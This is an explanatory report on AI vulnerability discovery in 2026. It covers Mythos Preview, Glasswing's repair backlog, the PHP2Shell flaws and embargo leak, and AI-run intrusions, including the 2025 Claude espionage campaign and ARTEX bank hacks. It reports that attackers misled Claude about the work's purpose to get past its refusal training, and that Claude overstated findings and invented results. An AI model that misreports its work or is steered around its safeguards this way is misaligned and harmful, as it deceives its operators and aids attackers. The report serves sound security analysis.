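Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, eight days after Ptacek's essay. It did not release the model publicly, but gave companies and open-source groups access through Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in important software. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and linked several flaws into a single attack.

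This is strong evidence against the view that layered defences would stop AI from exploiting flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test building exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the gain came from ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and leaves the browser's standard protections on. But a model can get full marks by running its own code inside the browser's sandbox, so a high score doesn't show that it can escape the sandbox.

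Whole networks have more layers. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine in April whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success on the Zero Energy network is stronger evidence that AI can attack such systems, though that network had no security team.

The objection about undocumented techniques has held up better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw, according to Epoch AI. That fits the prediction of endless variations on known kinds of flaw. But this limit protects few jobs because, as Ptacek notes, the most damaging discoveries tended to be the boring ones. There is less evidence about formal tools. Anthropic's team gave Opus 4.6 standard analysis tools and no special instructions, so it evidently didn't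 need an expert to guide it to those 500 flaws, though an expert with better tools might have found others.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had improved the search for flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the models, and spending that much on older models might have produced a similar rise. The company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further, calling it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

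The program curl, which transfers data between computers, was a hard test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and its severity was low. The result supports Epoch AI's conclusion that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, so it weakens Anthropic's claim about one model more than it weakens Ptacek's claim about AI in general. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage might be fewer false alarms and better ranking of flaws, both of which save human time.

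### How many flaws people have fixed

Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and the people who maintain them are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the results, which showed these totals on 2 November.

| What Anthropic counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates: every crash or suspected flaw Claude produced, before checking | 37,966 |
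| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reports sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Most press coverage in November used a lower number of repairs. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, took the figures in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings with 7,349 entries. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave totals of 217 findings marked fixed, 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and 193 that it had not yet reported.

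Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 fixes in the ledger are only part of the 629 on the dashboard. The dashboard counts any reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied, so it is the better measure of repair. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them according to the dashboard, compared with 4% according to the ledger. VulnCheck's statement that the project had gained only 15 fixes since September also undercounts repairs, since the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period.

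Some coverage divided the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate below 2% on either count. This rate is a poor measure of maintainers' work, because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. It does show how much work is held up before reports reach them. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after a firm's review. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledged that many confirmed flaws were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them.

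VulnCheck also took the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a second report of a flaw that Claude had already found, so these entries can't show that other people were finding them. Garrity (2026) gives better evidence for VulnCheck's point in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counting 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

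### How a backlog grows

Suppose the maintainers of a program can deal with 20 reports a week and receive 18. They keep up. An AI scanner then raises the number to 40 a week, and the maintainers work no faster. If A is the number of reports that arrive each week and R is the number the maintainers can handle, then whenever A is larger than R,

backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (A − R) × t.

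Suppose a software team can handle 20 flaw reports a week and receives 18. If an AI scanner raises the number of reports to 40 a week, the team handles only two more than before, and the backlog grows by 20 a week. After a year the backlog reaches 1,040 reports, and a new report waits another year for its turn. If a better scanner then finds 80 flaws a week, the team still handles only 20, and the backlog grows by 60 a week.

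Anthropic's figures also show flaws being reported faster than they are patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard totals recorded in a message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. Over the next 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the number of reported flaws without a patch grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

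The real delay should be shorter, because some reports are false, maintainers will decide not to fix others, and they have had little time to fix the newest. But the earlier queue of candidate flaws awaiting review is growing faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reported that the company had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the company had roughly 9,000 more candidates, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 in total.

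A long queue of flaws does less harm if maintainers fix the dangerous ones first, and AI could help by ranking them. So far Claude has rated too many flaws as severe for its ratings to help much. In Garrity's comparison of findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical.

### The cost of false reports

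Maintainers have to check false reports as well as real ones. If a maintainer spends c hours on each report and a share p of the reports describe real flaws, the maintainer spends an average of c/p hours checking reports for each real flaw. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. At that rate, a maintainer would read about 1.06 reports for every real flaw.

In November, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, described 34 reports the project had received from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, but had not yet assessed the other nine. The maintainers had therefore assessed about 4.2 reports for every vulnerability they confirmed.

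The two rates differ partly because of what they measure. In Anthropic's rate, a bug counts as real even if a maintainer won't fix it, for example because an attacker could never reach that code. The rate also covers only findings the firms reviewed, and Anthropic gave priority to those that looked most severe. Another reason is that curl has unusually few flaws. If a scanner raises the same number of false alarms in every program, a larger share of its reports will be false where few real flaws remain, so that share should rise as maintainers repair their code.

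Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because of what its maintainers called an "avalanche". The false reports that flooded projects in 2025 were cruder and often came from people who had pasted a chatbot's answer into an email, hoping for a reward. Anthropic now describes the typical AI report as high-quality, and the confirmation rate among reviewed findings supports this. But in April, jericho.blog still cited accounts of people receiving waves of "absolute slop".

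Fake exploits also waste defenders' time. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the total for 2025. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-publicised flaws, but the most frequent reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no exploit at all. Reviewers can spot these entries quickly, so each one takes less time than a plausible report about code that turns out to be safe.

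### More than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities

Glasswing accounts for a tiny part of the rise in known flaws. The usual measure is the number of entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, each identifying one publicly disclosed flaw. The catalogue leaves out flaws that companies keep private and some that maintainers fix without an announcement. An entry doesn't mean that anyone has attacked the flaw.

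Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, came from Anthropic. The rest of the surge came from many people using a variety of tools, much as Ptacek had predicted would happen once expert attention became abundant.

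VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that had stayed steady. Because the number of flaws doubled, the number exploited would also have doubled, from 670 to about 1,400, if the rate was the same in both years. Narrower counts of exploited flaws also rose. Google's team counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Cisco Talos research that found additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37% from a year earlier, while the number of published flaws rose 105%. These counts grew by different amounts, so the true growth in exploitation is uncertain.

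Attackers had exploited only two of Anthropic's 442 CVEs by November, compared with about six expected at the general rate. VulnCheck took this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. The number would also be low if Glasswing worked, since its purpose is to get flaws repaired before attackers learn of them. One of the two exploited flaws was a critical database flaw in Ghost, apparently the one from Carlini's procedure. Attackers could exploit it without getting past a sandbox, which fits jericho.blog's reply about layered defences.

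Some companies have repaired flaws almost as fast as AI finds them. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws by Talos's count, including 85 critical ones and one that attackers had already exploited. The September update covered 975, and the monthly average before June was about 100. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times its usual number of patches. These companies own their code and pay people to maintain it, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Too few people are repairing flaws partly because money is short, and Microsoft's fourteenfold increase in repairs shows how much a large company can reduce that shortage.

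After Microsoft releases a patch, its customers still have to decide how soon to install it and what it might disrupt. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, points out that some flaws are far easier to exploit than others, so the number of fixes in an update doesn't help customers much. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed and what the business would lose. A scanner can look up whether attackers are using a flaw and often whether the machine is exposed, but estimating the loss requires knowing what the business uses the machine for, such as whether a hospital's surgeons need it on Monday.

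### Whether to remove the human reviewer

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", which is the best evidence for removing people from it. The firms rejected as false 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or about one in 17. During the review, real flaws stayed open, and attackers with similar models could look for them. Carlini's procedure already uses a separate AI run to check each finding. If such a run catches most of the false reports, the delay from adding a human check could cause more loss than the check prevents, and reviewers would be security-obsolete at this task.

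Anthropic has partly acted on this argument. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project at its maintainers' request and leaves them to sort the findings. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. This speeds up reporting, which raises A in the queue arithmetic without raising R, but it also moves the checking from firms that Anthropic pays to maintainers who may be volunteers.

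Cornelißen's AI-assisted search, KIberschutz, sends maintainers a finding only after a cross-check and with a proof they can reproduce. Cornelißen reports that maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings, compared with about 12% of Anthropic's. The samples differ in size and perhaps in difficulty, and Cornelißen doesn't say how much of the cross-checking a person does. The comparison is therefore better evidence for careful verification than for human verification.

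Machines will probably take over confirming crashes before any other part of review, because they can run the test and check the result. Judging whether a flaw matters is harder to automate. A maintainer knows which uses of a program are normal and which inputs an attacker could control, and Claude's inflated severity ratings suggest that it often lacks this information. Maintainers can write some of it down for a scanner to use, which would reduce their advantage over time.

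People are also still useful for writing repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two 2026 models to patch six complex, serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some of the bad patches passed their tests, so a project that relied on tests alone would have accepted them. Six difficult cases can't establish a failure rate for ordinary flaws.

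While there is a backlog of reported flaws, adding a capable reviewer or maintainer helps far more than adding another person to search for flaws, who would mostly make the backlog longer. This is a strong reason to think that people are not yet obsolete at repairing flaws, even where they are nearly obsolete at finding familiar kinds. The reason would be weaker if reviewers merely approved what the AI had found, because a step can delay a process without being useful.

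The backlog may also shrink by itself. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. New code will keep adding flaws, though, including code from the AI industry. The site jericho.blog counted 265 disclosed flaws in the agent program OpenClaw in 69 days. Old equipment is slower to repair, however capable AI becomes. Ptacek expects attackers to turn to routers and printers, and patching some of these requires someone to drive to the building and press a button.

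## The PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that web servers use to build pages when people open them. WordPress and Drupal, two popular systems for publishing websites, depend on PHP, and by some estimates more than 70% of all websites use it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers call PHP2Shell. Several of the people and organisations involved have published dated accounts, which make it possible to distinguish AI's contributions from those of people.

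Both flaws were in PHP itself, so even a carefully written site could be vulnerable. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a statement from the non-profit organisation that pays some of PHP's developers, describes both as memory errors. If a request used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete. A badly timed fatal error could also leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, an attacker with no account could run commands on the server. On one common set-up, the attack worked before any of the site's own code ran, so a login page could not stop it. *PHP2Shell and Docker* (Kubisz, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz demonstrated an attack on standard copies of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla.

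### The repair that stalled

*A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, a history by Calif, the security firm that reported the main flaw, starts in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser discovered that attackers could exploit the way PHP enforced its memory limit. In 2020 a user reported that certain long inputs made PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report attracted little attention.

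The next clue came from a 2024 audit by the company Quarkslab. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month review with a scope limited by its budget. While fixing an issue Quarkslab had found, a developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem. Developers thought an attacker might be able to exploit it, but they found no concrete way and turned to flaws with a clearer impact.

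The security team designed several repairs, but each might break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, and its members feared choosing the wrong repair. Few developers knew this part of PHP well enough to help, and those who did had other duties. Work stopped and restarted over months, in what the Foundation called "a structural failure". *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that officials took no action in 2024. The Foundation instead described repeated attempts by the developers, though these did not make users safer.

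People had therefore known about the underlying problem for about two years without fixing it. They lacked proof that it was dangerous, which researchers using AI later supplied, and agreement on who should bear the burden of the repair, which no search for flaws could settle directly. But the proof made agreement easier, because broken extensions are a minor harm compared with a hole that lets strangers take over servers. The Foundation has also started to let the security team decide by majority, a change it could have made in 2024 without any AI.

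### Twelve days from audit to report

By the summer of 2026 the Foundation had set up a team to help with security reports and had worked with the open-source security project Alpha-Omega to scan PHP using Anthropic's Claude Mythos. PHP also joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that connects researchers with the maintainers of open-source software. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the programme gives participating projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts.

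Calif began its audit under the programme on 30 July. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, it used GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model never broke through AISI's Zero Energy network. Calif dates its first discovery to about 1 August. The researchers kept looking for better versions of the attack and found two that worked reliably. On 11 August, a Calif researcher whom the Foundation names as Ryan A reported the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. On 24 August, Wiz reported further ways to exploit it, and OpenAI added more on 18 September.

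Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reported that AI-assisted researchers took two weeks to exploit a bug that had "stumped human developers". That speed supports the view that AI can finish work that people leave undone. But the developers had stopped looking for an exploit partly because they had more pressing flaws to fix, so the two-year delay doesn't show how long a determined human search would have taken.

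Calif gives a person more of the credit, attributing the discovery to "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", meaning Esser's work from 2004. Esser had by then joined Calif, as the firm announced in *MAD Bugs*, part of a series that paired AI models with human experts. Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because every major AI lab had already audited PHP with AI. Earlier in the year, the firm had searched for another family of PHP flaws and found none that worked against the default settings. The later success therefore depended partly on where the researchers told the model to look.

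The earlier audits may instead have failed because they used weaker models than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new. OpenAI's independent report suggests that a search could succeed without Esser, although OpenAI's researchers may have given their model similar hints. The 2004 findings and the 2020 bug report were public, so a model could have learned about them in training. A fair test would run GPT-5.6 Sol on the unrepaired code many times, include Calif's questions in half the runs, and compare how often it found the flaw with and without them.

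### How much direction wp2shell needed

An attack found in July gives some idea of what the same family of models can do with less expert guidance. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find wp2shell, which combines two vulnerabilities in the core of WordPress and lets an anonymous visitor run code on a standard installation. The company published a warning on 17 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. It withheld the details over the weekend so that site owners could update, then published Kues's account, *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), on 20 July.

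Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the model took just over ten hours and cost about $25. Kues adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem, instructing the model to reason from first principles and find a complete route from anonymous visitor to running code, using up to four agents and at least six hours. CyberInsider adds that Kues supplied a clean copy of the latest stable WordPress code and told the model not to consult changelogs or compare patches online. These rules kept the model from rediscovering flaws that developers had already fixed. The minimum time presumably kept it from stopping early.

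Kues chose the target, the goal and the working conditions, while the model found the first flaw and a complicated route from it to full control. Calif's questions about PHP drew on much more specialised knowledge. If a general prompt was enough for WordPress, Esser's knowledge may have shortened the PHP search without being essential to it. But the comparison is weak because it rests on one success in different software, and Kues's skill in adapting the prompt may also have mattered.

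The two prices in the title of Kues's account, $25 and $500,000, measure different things. The $25 covers one successful run and leaves out Kues's time and any failed searches. The broker's price of $500,000 partly reflects scarcity, so it should fall if many people can repeat the search. Calif and another firm, Hacktron, had each reproduced the whole attack by the end of that first weekend, before copies appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. So several expert teams could already do this, at least once they knew there was something to find.

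Calif then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to work out what an attacker could do after breaking in. This took less than an hour, and Calif estimates in *The WordPress Chain Massacre* that a skilled operator would usually have needed a few weeks. The time saved is strong evidence that AI multiplies what an expert can do. Calif subtitled the post "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding", but it is less clear that understanding must stay human, because Calif did not compare its experts with novices using the same agent.

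### Ten weeks of repair

Repairing PHP took about six times as long as finding the exploit.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Calif's audit to first report | 30 July to 11 August | 12 | Researchers with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| First report to proposed repair | 11 August to 25 September | 45 | PHP developers, with AI helping to check reports |
| Proposed repair to final code | 25 September to 18 October | 23 | PHP developers |
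| Final code to public release | 18 to 21 October | 3 | PHP developers, software distributors and hosting companies |

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates for the code. Before the repair, PHP stopped as soon as a request reached its memory limit, even if it was halfway through building something. Now it records the problem and finishes the current step before stopping. The old behaviour affected code throughout PHP, so the developers had to change 390 files.

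Barnes (2026) interviewed the Foundation's Volker Dusch about this work in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Dusch credited three developers, Ilija, Arnaud and Jakub, who spent their days and nights on the code. They could drop everything else because the Foundation pays them full time. An unpaid maintainer with another job could not have done so. They had to find every instance of the dangerous pattern, because "if we miss one it's a problem".

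On 19 November PHP released repairs for seven more critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Human repairs can therefore be incomplete, like the AI patches that Mierczuk and colleagues tested. AI does well at tasks like searching 390 files for one pattern, so this error is a better argument for adding AI to the repair team than for removing the people.

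The Foundation already uses AI to check reports and group those that share a cause, but it insists that a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVEs and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If AI could reliably reject most of the bad reports, the same people would have more time for repairs, and each would become more valuable for a while.

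### How the embargo broke

The organisations involved had agreed to an embargo, under which a flaw stays secret until a set date so that users can install the fix as soon as attackers learn of it. They needed one because the PHP project releases source code and most people get PHP from somebody else. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the publishers of ready-made server images each had to prepare their own version. Dusch's team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that PHP no longer supports. Cloudflare and similar companies prepared filters to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the PHP team did not know.

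Each organisation that learned of the flaw could protect more users, but it could also leak. If n organisations know a secret and each has an independent chance q of leaking it, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 30 organisations had a 2% chance of leaking the secret, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. AI could reduce this risk by shortening the repair, since a secret is easier to keep for one week than for ten, but somebody would still have to tell the distributors.

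The organisations had planned the release for Thursday 22 October, and the Foundation thought the process had worked well until two days before. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the identification numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. Someone also posted anonymously about the flaws on Hacker News, a technology forum, and screenshots of the post spread after it disappeared. The company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The Foundation believed the video helped people develop exploits faster. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. They could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

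Chainguard, a company that supplies secure server images, published images containing the repair more than six hours early. Anyone could then compare the old and new versions to see what had changed, and Dusch warned that people can now turn such a comparison into an exploit much faster than before. AI has therefore made this kind of human error more dangerous, even though AI did not cause it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. If those reports were right, waiting would have left Chainguard's customers exposed while keeping little secret from attackers. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the evidence does not support the reports. The Foundation had examined several supposed exploits on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. Dusch later found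 that some circulating exploits worked only against a specially modified server image.

Amazon's records give Lorenc's argument some support. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, which puts it on 17 October, three days before the public leak. Someone might have leaked the flaw privately, or an attacker might have found it independently. However, one recorded attempt does not show that anyone had a working exploit. Chainguard's early release also helped only the customers who installed it, and it let every attacker study the fix.

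OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for disclosing flaws that AI finds. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, under this plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This leaves the most sensitive decision with people who know the software and its distributors, but it does not stop a chosen recipient from breaking the agreement.

### Patch day and after

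Daniel Scherzer, a PHP developer, published the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). InfoQ reports that people who run websites then spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to tell that it was running. Kubisz explains that this was difficult because many self-hosted programs, such as budgeting tools and wikis, contain their own undisclosed copy of PHP, and each remains vulnerable until its publisher rebuilds it.

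Bad advice made the work harder. Daubois found that the most commonly recommended temporary setting protected against only one of the two flaws. The official notice for the more dangerous flaw, which involved the memory limit, listed a different measure first, one that none of the write-ups Daubois read had mentioned. An AI system that answered site owners' questions from those write-ups would have repeated the mistake, which someone who had read the official notices could correct.

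Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert that day calling for immediate patching. As with the invented hospital's records server, whether to take a site offline depends on who needs it. A museum can close its website for a day with little disruption, but a pharmacy that takes prescriptions online may not be able to.

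VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000, about 15%, showed versions that PHP's maintainers no longer support, and only 85,000 were running the latest releases available before the emergency patches. Greig notes that these figures show how widely PHP is used, not how many systems were vulnerable. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. If they are right, installing the patches would take longer than developing them.

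Site owners had reacted quickly to wp2shell in July. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* found that 25% of organisations using WordPress had a vulnerable server exposed to the internet when the flaws became public, and only 10% did a day later. Wiz still saw several attackers succeed. PHP users probably took longer to patch, because WordPress can install its own security updates, while PHP updates usually pass through distributors first.

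Attackers also tried to exploit PHP2Shell, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies detected attempts before the patches came out. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that watchTowr saw attempts against both flaws but had not established how many organisations attackers had broken into. Counts of attempts are a poor measure of damage because they include failed and fake exploits.

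In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, the researcher James Pavur (2026) asked whether unskilled people could now break into any website with a few good prompts. To find out how easy the attack was, Pavur put an unpatched PHP server online and offered bitcoin to anyone who could get in. Tom's Hardware reports in *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* that a hacker broke in and claimed the reward. The flaws were therefore usable outside a laboratory, but we cannot infer from one hacker's success what a beginner with an AI model could do.

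### Where more people would have helped

Three organisations reported the memory-limit problem within two weeks in August, so another person searching for it that month would have added little. An extra developer who knew PHP's memory code could have made a large difference, especially in 2024 and 2025. If such a developer costs $200,000 a year, that is about four cents for each of the 5.1 million addresses that VirusTotal counted, far less than the cost of an hour's emergency work on each server.

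This calculation assumes that the extra developer would have finished the repair, which is uncertain because the security team's decision process was also to blame. The Foundation changed that process and asked for money. It wants the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). It has an unusually good case, since those companies had just paid for a day of emergency patching that an earlier repair might have spared them.

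## How much human direction AI-run intrusions need

In the PHP and WordPress searches, researchers chose the software and told the AI model what to look for. A criminal or a spy has more to decide, including which organisation to attack, how to get in, whether the results are real and what to do with anything stolen. Intrusions since 2025 differ widely in how many of these decisions a person made, ranging from those in which AI only helped to write tools to those in which nobody ordered an attack.

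### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The 80–90% figure that Bengio and colleagues cited for AI's share of the work comes from this case.

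The hackers' software divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets. They also misled Claude about the purpose of the work, since Anthropic trains it to refuse such requests. Claude then mapped a target's systems, found a flaw, and wrote and tested an exploit, but a person had to approve the attack itself. Once inside, Claude gathered passwords and worked out which systems they opened, and a person authorised it to go further with them. Claude sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, and a person made the final choice of what to take. The hackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer operations.

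Anthropic gives timings for two typical jobs. Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. Extracting a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The remaining human effort presumably went into work outside these examples, such as building the software and choosing targets.

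A ten-minute review can matter a great deal if it catches a serious mistake, and Claude made many. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside researchers were sceptical when the report appeared, because it contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that they could have used to look for the same activity. Anthropic also did not name the victims or explain how it had calculated the 80–90%. It had a commercial reason to stress Claude's abilities, since the report recommends them to defenders, but its admission that Claude invented results works against that interest. The activity records also support the general finding of a high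 degree of automation, though they are weaker evidence for any exact percentage. At its peak, the system made several requests a second, far too many for people to have typed each one.

### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

The espionage group had to build its own attack software, but a year later an attacker could download something similar. ARTEX is a penetration testing tool, developed in China and originally open-source, whose AI agents turn plain-language instructions into commands. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identified the servers behind a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial firms between late September and early October 2026.

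The attacker used ARTEX mainly to find vulnerabilities and break into particular services, according to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers use to check the progress of loans, and into another through a system for employees working on mobile devices. Yegaram Savings Bank reported that the breach affected 40,000 people, and Shinhan Bank reported 25,000. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reported that far fewer people were affected at KB Kookmin Bank (119) and Hana Bank (89). *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the number of targeted banks at nine or more and reported that CrowdStrike thought a 26-year-old in China might be involved.

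The attacker still had to set the agents' task, and CrowdStrike found a Chinese-language document on the servers specifying how the agents should carry out the tests. The attacker also had to work out what to do with the stolen data. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find Korean groups on the messaging service Telegram that trade in such data. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the motive was financial, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says the records showed no specific plan for making money.

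ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also ran some Claude Code sessions on models from two other developers, so the advice about buyers may not have come from Anthropic's model. Because the attacker could switch models, a refusal from one company's model might not have stopped the campaign.

On 13 November, the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, a tool that needs very little human input once someone has set the objective, according to the summary in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* by the security company Arete. ARTEX's developer, who said it was for security testing, had withdrawn the public version in October, but archived copies and modified versions remain available. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host ARTEX. A Japanese-led investigation found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used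 since October, most of them hosting tools like ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Neither figure gives the number of attackers, since one person can run many servers and some of Arete's addresses may belong to legitimate testers.

Experienced groups use ARTEX too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that used it against several high-value targets. The group may use ARTEX for routine break-ins and keep its own staff for choosing targets and interpreting what it steals, as the hackers did in 2025. If so, human skill still gives it an advantage over a lone beginner with the same tool.

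### Three attackers in Japan

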